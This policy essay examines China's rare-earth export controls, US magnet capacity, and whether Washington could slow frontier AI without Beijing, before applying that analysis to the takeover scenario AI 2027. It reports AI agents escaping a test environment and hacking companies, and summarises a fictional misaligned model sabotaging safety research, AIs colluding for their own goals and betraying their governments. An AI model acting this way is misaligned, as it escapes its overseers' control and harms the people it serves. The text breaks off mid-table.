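In September 2010 Japan detained the captain of a Chinese fishing boat that had collided with its coast guard vessels near islands both countries claim. Chinese shipments of rare earths to Japan then largely stopped for about two months. Beijing denied ordering an embargo. It had already cut its export quotas for every country that July, so it is unclear how much of the shortage was aimed at Japan. Prices rose as much as tenfold, according to the IEA's *Rare earth elements*.

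Japan looked for another supplier of rare earths and tried to use less of them. In 2011 a state agency and the trading house Sojitz agreed to put $250 million into Lynas, an Australian mining company, in return for future supply. Lynas's plant in Malaysia is now one of the two largest rare-earth refineries outside China. The Japanese government worked with manufacturers to redesign products, and the IEA reports that the country's total rare-earth demand is now 30% below its 2010 level.

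By widely cited estimates, China's share of Japan's rare-earth imports fell from about 90% in 2010 to roughly 60% a decade later. But Japan made much less progress with heavy rare earths, and after 16 years of effort it was still exposed to the same threat. When Beijing tightened its controls on Japan in 2026, Japan's dysprosium imports fell by 82% in the first half of the year.

One reason is that the high prices did not last. Molycorp, the American company that had reopened the Mountain Pass mine in California, went bankrupt in 2015 after prices fell. China dropped its quotas that year after losing a case at the World Trade Organization, so buyers had less reason to pay more for supplies from elsewhere. Japan's share of the world's sintered magnet production fell from nearly half in 2005 to about 5% in 2024.

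### What the United States has built

The Defense Department's 2025 agreement with MP Materials, which now owns Mountain Pass, is meant to prevent another collapse like Molycorp's. For ten years, it guarantees the company at least $110 a kilogram for neodymium-praseodymium, the main rare-earth ingredient in magnets. The government also took a stake in MP, provided financing and promised to buy magnets from a future plant, according to finanzen.at's *MP Materials posts surprise adjusted profit* (2026).

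MP expects to sell about 1,000 tonnes in the last quarter of 2026 at roughly $100 a kilogram. The government will probably add about $8 a kilogram, or $8 million for the quarter. If Chinese producers drove the price down to $60, the payment would rise to about $50 a kilogram, or $50 million a quarter. Beijing could still flood the market, but American taxpayers would cover most of MP's loss.

The IEA calculates in its *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2026* (2026) that, for a typical refinery outside China, price support raises the annual rate of return by 2.4 percentage points and costs the government $18 million a year. Cash grants raise the return by 1.3 points for $3.5 million a year. Grants therefore attract investors at a lower cost per point of return, but they would not keep a finished plant open through a long period of low prices.

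The table separates American projects that were operating in November 2026 from those that were only planned.

| Project | Status | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Mountain Pass, California | produced 1,018 tonnes of neodymium-praseodymium in the third quarter | continue expanding output |
| MP's Independence plant, Texas | General Motors has approved its magnets | first sales in late 2026, then slow growth |
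| Vulcan Elements, North Carolina | has begun making magnets | win customers' approval |
| MP's 10X plant, Texas | not yet operating | begin commissioning in late 2028 |
| Heavy rare-earth processing on US Army bases | announced in June 2026 | build the plants |

MP Materials (2026) reported no revenue from finished magnets through September. The Army project is a partnership with the company REalloys (Bennett, 2026, *Trump's rare earth agenda hits milestone*).

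Much of the other federal support goes to different minerals or will take longer to produce results. The Business Times reports that Perpetua Resources plans to produce antimony in Idaho by 2029, and that a $7.4 billion Tennessee refinery for copper, zinc and other minerals should open in 2030. Washington also agreed to take a stake in Trilogy Metals, which plans to mine copper in Alaska from 2031. Headline totals for "critical minerals" therefore overstate what Washington is spending to replace Chinese magnets.

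Agreements with allies are at an earlier stage. Trump announced several minerals deals at the Manila meeting of the Quad (the United States, Japan, India and Australia). They include a $20 billion initiative, according to Freedom Bunker's *Trump Says US Will Catch China On Rare Earth Mineral Production* (2026). In June the G7 countries agreed that by 2030 no single country outside the group should control more than 60% of the supply of rare earths and permanent magnets. China made 94% of sintered magnets in 2024, so the G7 has about four years to cut that share by more than a third.

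### The gap in magnet capacity

According to the IEA, the United States had the capacity to make about 4,500 tonnes of neodymium magnets a year in 2025, and China about 210,000. American factories were selling less than their capacity. China uses most of its magnets at home and exported only 57,392 tonnes that year, so the United States could become much safer without matching China's capacity.

A better target is the amount America imports directly from China. China shipped 619 tonnes of magnets to the United States in July 2025, a rate of about 7,400 tonnes a year. MP has said its 10X plant would raise its capacity to about 10,000 tonnes a year. On tonnage alone, American factories could therefore replace direct imports from China around 2029 or 2030. That would not cover the magnets that arrive inside motors and finished goods from other countries, or the heavy rare earths that many American-made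 magnets would need.

The shortage of magnet plants is worse than the shortage of raw material. At its third-quarter rate, Mountain Pass would produce enough neodymium and praseodymium in a year for roughly 11,000 tonnes of magnets, more than twice what American plants could make in 2025. Other countries outside China have the same problem. The table uses the IEA's figures for the four main magnet elements. The last column divides the IEA's estimate for all existing and announced projects by demand of about 60,000 tonnes in 2035.

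| Stage | Share of demand that existing plants can meet | Same plants in 2035, with planned expansions | All announced projects built by 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mining | 45% | about 50% | about 80% |
| Refining | 20% | 25% | under two-thirds |
| Magnets | 14% | well below 20% | about 30% |

Closing this gap will take time, even with enough money. New mines take about eight years on average. Refineries cost 20% to over 150% more to build outside China than inside it, and 50% more to run. Building enough non-Chinese plants to meet all demand outside China by 2035 would take about $60 billion, according to the IEA's *Rare earth elements have rapidly moved to the forefront*. That is small compared with the possible losses, but investors want committed customers before they build, and those customers first want to test the product.

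### Could Washington catch up in ten months?

Trump made two different claims in Manila: "We're gonna catch them within 10 months, they say" and "Everything that we need we'll have in 10 months" (McLaughlin, 2026, *Trump Says US Rare Earths Production Will Match China's Within 10 Months*). The first would mean matching China by September 2027, which is impossible for magnets because even MP's 10X plant won't begin commissioning until more than a year later.

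The second claim is easier to fulfil, because the United States needs far less than China produces. dpa-AFX's *Holen China in zehn Monaten ein* (2026) notes that Trump didn't explain what he counted as a need or which countries' output he included. But the forecasts contradict this claim too. The consultancy Benchmark Mineral Intelligence estimates that American output meets 42% of demand for the two most-used rare earths, and that imports will still cover nearly a quarter in five years, according to The News International's *China's control of rare earths takes center stage ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026). If the American share rises steadily over those five years, it would reach about 48% of demand by September 2027.

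Trump's optimism has a basis in real growth. Neodymium-praseodymium output at Mountain Pass rose 41% in a year. But the mine's concentrate output fell 3% in the same quarter, so MP was refining more of its ore rather than mining more. Washington is also about to miss an earlier target of ending its reliance on Chinese critical minerals by January 2027. Reuters' *Trump may need to allow Chinese minerals as U.S. industry struggles* (2026) found in July that American miners and processors were not ready.

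### Why heavy rare earths will take longer

The ores at Mountain Pass and at Lynas's Australian mine contain plenty of light rare earths such as neodymium but little of the heavy rare earths dysprosium and terbium, so expanding the mines adds little to the supply of those two. Clay deposits richer in the heavy elements exist in Brazil, Malaysia, Laos and Madagascar, but companies outside China know less about how to process them.

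A higher price for one rare earth is also a weak incentive to mine more of it, because every ore contains a fixed mixture of elements. A company that wants more dysprosium must also dig up and separate cheap elements such as cerium and lanthanum. Those two make up almost half of all rare earths by volume, while the four magnet elements account for 96% of the value. Dysprosium could double in price without making a new mine profitable if nobody wants the rest of the mine's output. Oxford Economics' *Policy and concentrated supply set to drive rare-earth magnet prices* (2026) also notes that the markets for dysprosium and terbium are smaller than those for the light magnet elements, with more concentrated supply and more exposure to export controls.

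Redesigning magnets and motors could help sooner than opening new mines. Grain boundary diffusion adds dysprosium or terbium along the boundaries between a magnet's crystals, where it does most to resist heat, so the magnet needs less of it. But patents cover much of the technique, and only one company outside China supplies the equipment, reportedly at more than ten times the Chinese price. Magnet makers can also substitute another heavy element, but Beijing can restrict that too, as it tried to do with holmium. Motors without rare earths would avoid the problem, but the IEA estimates that rare-earth motors use 20–40% less energy than ordinary ones, so many buyers would lose efficiency by switching.

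Recycling will help mostly after 2030. The motor of an electric car contains 2 to 4 kilograms of magnets, which recyclers usually get only when the car is scrapped. At 3 kilograms each, the 300,000 electric cars sold in 2014 contain about 900 tonnes of magnets, while the 17 million sold in 2024 contain about 51,000 tonnes. Most of those newer cars will stay on the road until the late 2030s. For now, most recycled material is factory scrap, and most of that is in China because the magnet factories are there. The IEA thinks that by 2050 recycling could reduce the need for newly mined rare earths by up to 35%.

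### What the threat costs Beijing

China has lost few sales so far. Its magnet exports in 2025 were only 1.3% lower than the year before, according to S&P Global, even though shipments fell sharply in April and May. The world market for rare earths is worth about $6.4 billion a year, so even a large loss of customers would hardly affect an economy the size of China's.

The controls have done more damage to China's market position. Buyers kept paying a premium for magnets from other countries after Chinese exports recovered, which gives new producers a better chance of covering their higher costs. China's share of rare-earth refining fell from 90% in 2023 to 85% in 2025 as plants opened in the United States and Malaysia, according to Hindustan Times' *China's lead in critical minerals*. Some of the growth outside China began before the April 2025 controls, so the controls did not cause all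 of it. But public financing commitments for critical minerals more than quadrupled between 2023 and 2025, according to IEA figures in Khaleej Times' *Investment in critical minerals falls in 2025*.

Beijing is also trying to slow its competitors. In June 2026 it added MP Materials and USA Rare Earth to its export control list, according to BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies. Chinese companies may not sell dual-use goods to firms on that list, which makes specialised equipment harder to obtain. The two companies may be able to buy it elsewhere, but they would pay more and wait longer.

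The most immediate risk for Beijing is American retaliation. Washington showed in 2025 that it could cut off chip-design software and aircraft engines within weeks, and it could further restrict the equipment that Chinese chipmakers still buy. Bringing back the suspended rare-earth controls would also end the truce, as NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* points out, and China would lose its relief from American tariffs. Delaying licences is less risky because Beijing can deny doing it, but delays still encourage foreign companies to find other suppliers, though more slowly than an open ban would.

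### The years ahead

The threat should remain strong against the United States until at least late 2028, because no large new magnet plant is due before then. For light rare earths, it should weaken between about 2029 and 2031 if MP's 10X plant works and customers approve its magnets quickly. For heavy rare earths, it is more likely to weaken in the early or middle 2030s, since the American plants are only planned and Japan still depended on China after 16 years. Even if the United States produces enough for its own magnet factories, shortages in allied countries that supply parts will also affect American companies.

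A stockpile could shorten these periods fastest. The IEA estimates that a reserve covering a year of exposed imports for every country outside China would have a net operating cost of about $200 million. In the earlier model, this reserve would reduce L, the loss Washington expects from a cutoff, without any new mine. But much of the material would have to come from China, which could refuse licences to foreign governments building up reserves. A stockpile of oxide would also be little use to a carmaker unless someone outside China could turn it into magnets.

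Beijing could prolong its advantage by letting supplies flow and prices fall, as they did after 2011. MP's guarantee lasts ten years, but most of its competitors have none. American tariffs on allied countries could also weaken the projects meant to replace Chinese supply. Democrats will control Congress from January, and some have questioned the government's investments in private companies. The threat will last longest if, after several quiet years, governments and carmakers decide they no longer need to pay extra for supplies from outside China.

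## Can Washington slow frontier AI without Beijing's agreement?

China's control of the magnet supply should weaken as plants open elsewhere, but Beijing may still have bargaining power if Washington wants to slow AI development. In 2026 the heads of several leading American AI companies called for slower development so that safety work could keep up. If only the United States slows down, China gets closer or overtakes it. An American government that wanted a slowdown might therefore offer Beijing something, perhaps chips, in return for slowing down too.

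### What Beijing's consent is worth

Suppose Washington makes American laboratories reach each new level of ability D months later than they otherwise would. If Chinese laboratories carry on as before, the American lead shrinks by D months. But some Chinese progress comes from following the leaders, for example by training on the outputs of their models, and that part slows when they do. If f is the share of Chinese progress that depends on following,

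lead lost = (1 − f) × D

The delays and shares in this table are invented, but the two leads are close to published estimates.

| US lead | Delay | Share from following | Lead lost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 6 months | none | 6 months | US ahead by 1 month |
| 7 months | 12 months | none | 12 months | China ahead by 5 months |
| 7 months | 12 months | half | 6 months | US ahead by 1 month |
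| 14 months | 12 months | none | 12 months | US ahead by 2 months |

In the second row, Washington can't delay for a year and stay ahead unless China slows down too, so Beijing could demand major concessions. In the other rows, Washington could act alone, and China's agreement would only lengthen the lead it has left. Beijing has more bargaining power when Washington wants a longer delay or has a shorter lead.

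Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. With a seven-month lead, Washington could impose a one-year delay alone and stay ahead only if more than about 42% of Chinese laboratories' progress came from following US laboratories. This estimate probably slightly overstates the risk of losing the lead, because Chinese laboratories would have less left to copy as they caught up.

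### How long is the American lead?

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind the United States, and that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese laboratories could not follow American ones. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) cites an essay of 30 November in which Amodei says American laboratories are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead. He had put DeepSeek seven to 10 months behind in January 2025, so by his account the gap has changed little in almost two years.

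Estimates based on released models could understate the American lead because they leave out what companies keep to themselves. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib and Simon Goldstein (2026) point out that several of the worrying incidents of 2026 involved powerful American models that were still unreleased. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argued on ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier at all.

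A gap in months also doesn't measure how much better the leading model is. Amodei thinks AI has advanced much faster since the summer of 2026 because it now helps build its successors. If he is right, more progress happens in seven months than in 2025, and falling that far behind would be a bigger disadvantage.

The US lead looks longer when measured by computing power. In November 2025, Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimated that the United States had ten times as much computing power as China, and that this was worth one to two years. An analysis cited by Anthropic and reported by The Decoder puts the total computing capacity of Huawei's chips in 2026 at 4% of Nvidia's. That figure compares two chipmakers, so it leaves out the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies already own or rent abroad.

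ChinaTalk's estimate of 13 to 14 months falls within the range that Astral Codex Ten derives from computing power. This fits the view that learning from American models closes about half of the gap that the chip shortage would otherwise create. But both estimates are rough, and nobody can observe how far behind China would be without those models.

Both kinds of estimate leave out how well a country uses its AI. Astral Codex Ten predicts that China will do best at applications such as manufacturing and robots, and argues that Beijing is willing to accept somewhat weaker models if it can put them to work faster. If that is Beijing's strategy, it would have less reason to fear an American lead or to give anything up for a joint slowdown.

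### China in the debate on pacing

On 28 July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI laboratories published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". According to Fortune (2026), the signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development in case that became necessary, but did not ask it to slow development now.

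A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two other companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said afterwards that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

Amodei made the more detailed proposal on 12 September. He wanted outside evaluators placed in every frontier company, then common limits on the pace of progress among companies in democratic countries, and finally an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. He did not think the steps had to come strictly in that order, but he accepted that slowing AI worldwide would require China's cooperation. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes four levels of possible agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to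 a full pause.

In the same essay, he asked Washington to withhold powerful chips and chipmaking equipment from China and to crack down on remote access to overseas data centres (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). The Bureau of Industry and Security issued its remote access rule two months later.

Beijing concentrated on the chip proposals, objecting that the plan would keep China behind. The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026) reported that Guo Jiakun, the foreign ministry spokesman, condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and that the state-run *Global Times* called the essay a Cold War playbook. By contrast, Trump called the efforts to slow AI a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China eclipse the United States.

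Trump's answer shows why the argument that a slowdown needs China's consent had not yet given Beijing much leverage. That consent is valuable only to a government that wants to slow down, and in September Trump did not want to. The company leaders who did want a slowdown could not offer to ease export controls or tariffs in exchange.

A theoretical model of a race between two players gives another reason to doubt that chip controls alone would produce an agreement. The New Indian Express describes the model, which comes from a preprint by the Belgian university KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with AI risk. In one of its four outcomes, called Subversion, the leader pauses and the player behind sprints to catch up. This outcome ends when the player behind becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, but a shortage of chips doesn't have the same effect. The model can't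 show how much Beijing fears a catastrophe, but it implies that evidence of dangerous incidents could do more to win Chinese consent than another chip control.

Any agreement would also be hard to check, because a data centre training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering questions. By contrast, satellites could count the missiles that American and Soviet negotiators limited in the 1970s. In the earlier model of threats, q was the chance that Beijing would cut off supplies even after a concession. The chance of secret cheating similarly reduces how much Washington should concede for a promise to slow down.

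### Slowing down alone

ChinaTalk concludes that the United States would not necessarily need an agreement with China to regulate its laboratories. It considers two kinds of slowdown. In one, Washington limits what companies can use, such as computing power or AI that automates research. In the other, companies keep building but wait longer to release new models.

Limiting computing power would delay American laboratories less than it might seem, because each step up in ability takes several times as much computing as the last. If a tenfold advantage in computing power is worth 12 to 24 months, as Astral Codex Ten estimates, halving American computing power would set the laboratories back by about 0.3 times that (the base-10 logarithm of 2), or roughly four to seven months. That delay would erase between half and all of a seven-month lead, but at most about half of a 14-month lead. The case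 for acting alone therefore depends heavily on whether Chinese laboratories could keep up their pace with fewer American advances to follow.

Release delays should reduce the American lead even less. If American companies held each model for an extra six months, Chinese laboratories would wait six months longer for new models to learn from, so the gap between the two countries' best systems might hardly change. Chinese laboratories could still steal a model's parameters or pick up ideas from American researchers. The public might also believe that China had caught up, because the best American models would be unreleased.

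Amodei's second essay, of 30 November, proposed a slowdown that Washington could impose without China. Congress would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successor. If a company produced two such models a year, the waits would total four to six months. The actual delay should be shorter, since the company's staff and older models would keep working. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Amodei answered worries about China by arguing that the American advantage leaves room for reasonable precautions and that Washington has other ways to restrain Chinese laboratories.

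A company that slows down alone risks losing ground first to its American rivals. Anthropic has postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei called this "very substantial" because American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, and Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Washington could solve this problem without Beijing's agreement by applying the same rule to every American laboratory.

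Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress are less sure that a slowdown would do more good than harm. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, which they wrote with colleagues, calls for Washington to extend its lead over China first, partly to gain time to manage risks and partly to strengthen its hand in negotiations. In the table, that would turn the second row into the fourth. With a longer lead, Washington would have to concede less to win Beijing's consent, but the controls needed to extend the lead could make Beijing less willing to agree.

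Chinese laboratories seem unlikely to slow down just because American ones do. Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher, wrote in a personal blog post in September that he had no choice but to join the "cruel arms race", because other companies would continue if he stopped. He also did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to share the most advanced AI with everyone (Irene Zhang, *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, 2026). Because Liu was writing for himself, the post is weak evidence of what DeepSeek or the Chinese government would do.

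### What the leaders agreed in Washington and Shenzhen

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Washington in late September and again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The two governments' accounts of the talks overlap, but the American ones are more specific.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue, September | a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits | state media had described a planned AI-safety dialogue |
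| Incidents, September | a bilateral communication channel | also confirmed a channel |
| Military use, November | humans always involved in military decisions | AI should remain under human control |
| Further rules, November | "joint guardrails" | closer coordination on AI safety risks |

The incident channel is the most definite of these promises, but it still lacks basic details. The Greek technology site InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) noted that the White House did not say when the channel would start, which incidents would count or what information each side would share. In November, The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* described only an agreement in principle to explore such a mechanism.

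Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that for the channel to work, each government would first need to make its main AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. He suggested that an AI agent breaking into websites in either country could be one trigger.

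It is unclear whether the dialogue has formally met. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (Zhang, 2026) reported that American and Chinese teams discussed AI during trade consultations just before the Washington summit. The White House then announced that the "next exchange" would happen by November, so it may have counted those talks as the first. On 11 November, Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported that Bessent said Washington had begun the work by "establishing" the dialogue, but he described an exchange of testing practices as something he still expected. There is no confirmed report of a session in November.

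The accounts of Shenzhen differ most on weapons. Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported a more general statement by Xi that AI should remain under human control, according to Rediff (2026). Biden and Xi had agreed in November 2024 that a human must control any decision to use a nuclear weapon (China Focus, *The Window Before the Workarounds*, 2026). Bessent's version would extend that principle to other major military actions, but the Chinese wording does not clearly commit Beijing to this.

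Trump announced the guardrails in Washington the day after the meeting. He said of the technology, "Problem is, it may be too super." WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that nobody gave details of what the guardrails would require or when negotiations would start.

This was a change from September, when Trump said he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and claimed that China agreed, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Events at home may explain the change better than pressure from Beijing. WGCU connects the announcement with growing technology outages in the United States, which had led Trump to replace the White House's cyber director.

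### What does Beijing want in return?

Beijing wants a role in writing the rules for AI. Xi has called for a global governance framework among developing countries and presents China as a leader in open-source AI. *China Daily* objected to the American companies' plans, writing that a safety framework without China "is not quite global". Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* also quotes the newspaper's call for cooperation on risks that neither country can manage alone.

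Chinese officials have their own reasons to worry about AI. China's standards and internet regulators have warned that it may go beyond human control. Chen Yixin, a senior security official, wrote that AI in hostile hands could threaten China's political and ideological security as well as its infrastructure. Chen's concern could lead Beijing to tighten control of AI inside China without limiting how capable Chinese models become.

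There is no public evidence that Beijing has traded cooperation on AI safety for chips. If it had made the talks conditional on looser controls, the remote access rule would have been an obvious reason to suspend the talks. Instead, within days of Washington announcing the rule, Xi again called for coordination on AI risks, and China did not mention chips in its account of the meeting. But this cooperation has required very little of Beijing so far, so continuing it doesn't show that Beijing would accept real limits without getting something in return.

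A link with trade would be easy to hide, because the same officials have negotiated on both subjects. Bessent led the trade talks and prepared the incident channel, and the White House published the AI agreement in September together with tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods in each direction. But the package did not settle American complaints about rare-earth shortages, so Beijing had not given reliable magnet supplies in exchange for the dialogue.

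Salib and Goldstein expect China to reject any slowdown that would keep it permanently in second place. They want Washington to use "the threat of throttling" to pressure Beijing into a mutual deal instead of offering concessions for its consent. Beijing could respond by threatening to restrict magnet supplies, so the rare-earth controls might also help it resist limits on AI.

If Trump tries to turn his guardrails into limits on frontier AI, Beijing could ask for better chips in exchange for its agreement. Supplying them would be risky for Washington because they would help Chinese laboratories close the gap. With a smaller lead, Washington would have more to lose if the agreement collapsed, and Beijing could demand more to renew it.

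## Do AI takeover scenarios understate China's bargaining power?

An AI takeover scenario describes how AI systems with goals of their own could take control away from people. In the best-known example, the United States keeps using a dangerous system because it fears losing its lead to China. In such scenarios, China can ask for a slowdown, but when Washington refuses, the only threat China has left is war. These scenarios may understate China's options if Beijing can change American policy by withholding supplies.

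### What the scenarios let China do

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. Its chapter on China, *The Free World Must Prevail*, is more a strategic argument than a story. He expected superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) to give a decisive military advantage to a country with a lead of a year or more. He thought China could compete by building power plants faster than the United States and stealing American algorithms. China could already make 7-nanometre chips, the generation Nvidia used for the A100.

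He called a safety treaty "fanciful" because governments that took AI seriously enough to fear it would also believe that falling a few months behind could be permanent, which would give each a strong reason to break the treaty and race ahead. He wanted democratic countries to build a lead closer to two years than two months, and to use some of that time on safety at the critical moment. He thought Washington should set the rules from a position of dominance, as it did when it offered other countries peaceful nuclear technology in return for not building weapons.

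*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) came out in April 2025, the month Beijing introduced its rare-earth licences. It follows two fictional companies, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China, as they use AI to automate AI research. In mid-2026 China has about 12% of the world's AI computing power and DeepCent is six months behind, so the Chinese government starts merging the country's AI research under DeepCent. In February 2027 Chinese spies steal the parameters of OpenBrain's best model. By August DeepCent is only two months behind, though OpenBrain is still moving faster.

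That autumn OpenBrain's safety team finds signs that its newest model, Agent-4, is misaligned, meaning its goals differ from those its developers intended. Agent-4 also appears to be sabotaging safety research. In October a committee of company and government representatives has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4, and the story splits into two endings.

In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. China's leader, who now fears misaligned AI as well as American power, offers "unprecedented concessions" for a pause. The US president refuses because his side is winning. Two years later the American and Chinese AI systems negotiate a peace deal that serves their own goals, and the system they create together kills almost everyone in 2030.

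In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain replaces Agent-4 with a safer but weaker model, and by December DeepCent has caught up. OpenBrain still has five times as many chips, because Washington has made other American companies sell it most of theirs. Beijing wants a mutual slowdown and considers going to war if it can't get one. Diplomats discuss inspections and a joint research project, but neither government wants to be seen as giving in. The two countries don't agree on a treaty until the summer of 2028, when their AI systems negotiate it and the Chinese system secretly betrays its own government.

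| Text | Racing | Stealing | Attacking | Withholding supplies | Bargaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Situational Awareness*, China chapter | builds more power plants and chips | takes algorithms, perhaps whole models | could dominate militarily if it wins | not part of its route to catching up | treaty very unlikely to hold |
| *AI 2027* to October 2027 | merges its AI research | takes OpenBrain's best model | considers blockading or invading Taiwan | none | seeks a treaty, without success |
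| *AI 2027*, race ending | falls three months behind | none described | builds new weapons | none | offers concessions for a pause |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | catches up, then falls behind | none described | prepares to invade Taiwan, hints at nuclear war | none | seeks a mutual slowdown |

In *AI 2027*, China therefore bargains as well as races. It wants a treaty before Washington does, and in the slowdown ending it backs that request with a threat. Invading Taiwan would also let China withhold supplies, since TSMC still makes more than 80% of American AI chips in the story. *Superintelligence Strategy*, published by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang in March 2025, gives China a different threat. It argues that any state that tries to dominate through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, which it calls mutual assured AI malfunction.

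*AI 2027* treats minerals only as an engineering problem. In the notes, Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that the robot factories of 2028 will at first get their materials from existing mines, and that AI systems will later develop seabed mining and better ways of processing ore. The notes do not cover what happens if a government refuses to sell.

Washington, by contrast, repeatedly withholds supplies from China. It tightens its chip controls in August 2027 and, in the slowdown ending, again that December. By February 2028, American cyberattacks and the effort of defending against them are slowing Chinese progress by 40%. The notes list incoming chips and electricity as promising targets.

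### A magnet cut-off in October 2027

The October vote is close enough that a modest threat could change the result. In the race ending, the committee would vote to slow down if two of the six members who want to continue changed sides. Suppose that just before the vote, Beijing stops all exports of heavy rare earths and magnets to the United States and says it will resume them when Washington agrees to its terms.

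The first factories would probably close about five weeks later, which is roughly how long China's new licences took to contribute to the closure of Ford's Chicago plant in 2025. By then OpenBrain is making a year's worth of ordinary algorithmic progress every week, so it would make about five years' worth before the first car plant closed.

In *AI 2027*, superintelligence arrives in December, about two months after the vote. Kokotajlo and his colleagues thought events in 2027 could plausibly move up to five times faster or slower than they describe. The table's last column assumes shortages would develop as they did after April 2025.

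| Pace of AI progress | Time from vote to superintelligence | Likely shortages by then |
|---|---|---|
| Five times faster | 12 days | none |
| As written | 2 months | some car plants |
| Five times slower | 10 months | many car plants, some makers of turbine coatings |

A complete ban could work faster than the 2025 licences did, but manufacturers may also hold larger stockpiles by 2027. Neither difference would bring the closures forward to October, so the committee would be voting in expectation of a loss that had not yet happened.

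The cut-off would do almost nothing to OpenBrain at first, because the chips already in its data centres can run without new magnets. Chip factories would probably also keep running for months, since the yttrium shortage of 2026 hurt their suppliers before it hurt the factories. The White House could also reserve scarce magnets for the military and data centres, which would leave carmakers with even fewer.

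Investors would react before any factories closed. In the story, the White House uses a historic stock-market boom to reassure a public that dislikes AI. A sharp fall in share prices would deprive it of that argument within days. Car plant closures would add to the anger later, but voters might blame Beijing for them instead of OpenBrain, especially if the president told them that China was trying to stop America from winning.

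### What could Beijing ask for?

The outcome depends on what Beijing demands at least as much as on the size of the shortage. In the earlier model, Washington gives way only if the concession harms it less than the loss it expects to avoid. The harms listed below come from the story, but the last column is a judgement.

| Demand | Cost to Washington | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBrain stops and DeepCent continues | loses the lead within about two months | no |
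| Washington relaxes its chip controls | DeepCent gains computing power and speeds up | no |
| OpenBrain stops using Agent-4 | loses most or all of the lead | possibly |
| Both companies stop, with inspections | China might cheat | possibly, but it would take time |

No plausible magnet shortage would make this White House accept the first demand. The IEA puts exposed production outside China at $6.5 trillion a year. Even that comes to about $1.1 trillion over two months, and the United States would bear only part of it. Officials in the story believe losing the race would be a catastrophe, and they have already asked the Pentagon to plan attacks on Chinese data centres.

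The third demand has a better chance because four members of the committee already want it. In the slowdown ending, six members agree to shut down Agent-4 despite the drawbacks, because of public pressure and fear of what it might do, without any Chinese threat. In the race ending, a magnet cut-off might win the last two votes needed. The government members would be most likely to switch, since they would be held responsible for the closed factories.

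The threat might also lead undecided committee members to vote against shutting down Agent-4, if a shutdown looked like surrender to Beijing. When China was slow to issue rare-earth licences in 2025, Washington responded with export restrictions of its own, and it would have more reason to retaliate in this case. Beijing might do better to make the threat privately, so that the committee could present a shutdown as its own decision.

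Inspections would make the fourth demand easier to accept. *AI 2027* describes a simple version in which inspectors check that both countries have switched off their AI chips. In the story, the United States has 70% of the world's AI computing power and China has 10%. If each secretly kept 5% of its chips running, the United States would have seven times as much hidden capacity as China. Beijing would therefore have more to fear from cheating at equal rates, at least until one side became better at smuggling chips.

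But two governments that have just accused each other of theft and coercion could hardly arrange inspections in a few weeks, so the cut-off would probably not produce a treaty before superintelligence arrived. It would be most likely to change the story by tipping the vote on Agent-4, but even that is uncertain.

### A later threat would work better

The threat to cut off magnet exports would be more useful to Beijing in December 2027 of AI 2027's slowdown ending. OpenBrain and DeepCent are level at that point, but OpenBrain's extra chips mean it will soon pull ahead again. Beijing is already considering war, and a magnet cut-off would be a much less dangerous way to press for the same slowdown. Superintelligence is still four months away, which is long enough for a cut-off to force car plants to close.

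In February 2028 OpenBrain starts buying car factories to convert into robot factories, and expects to make a million robots a month by the middle of the year. Robots need motors, and the strongest compact motors use rare-earth magnets. The amount in each robot is an assumption in the table below. For comparison, an electric car's motor contains about three kilograms.

| Magnets per robot | Magnets needed for a million robots a month |
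|---|---|
| 1 kg | 12,000 tonnes a year |
| 3 kg | 36,000 tonnes a year |

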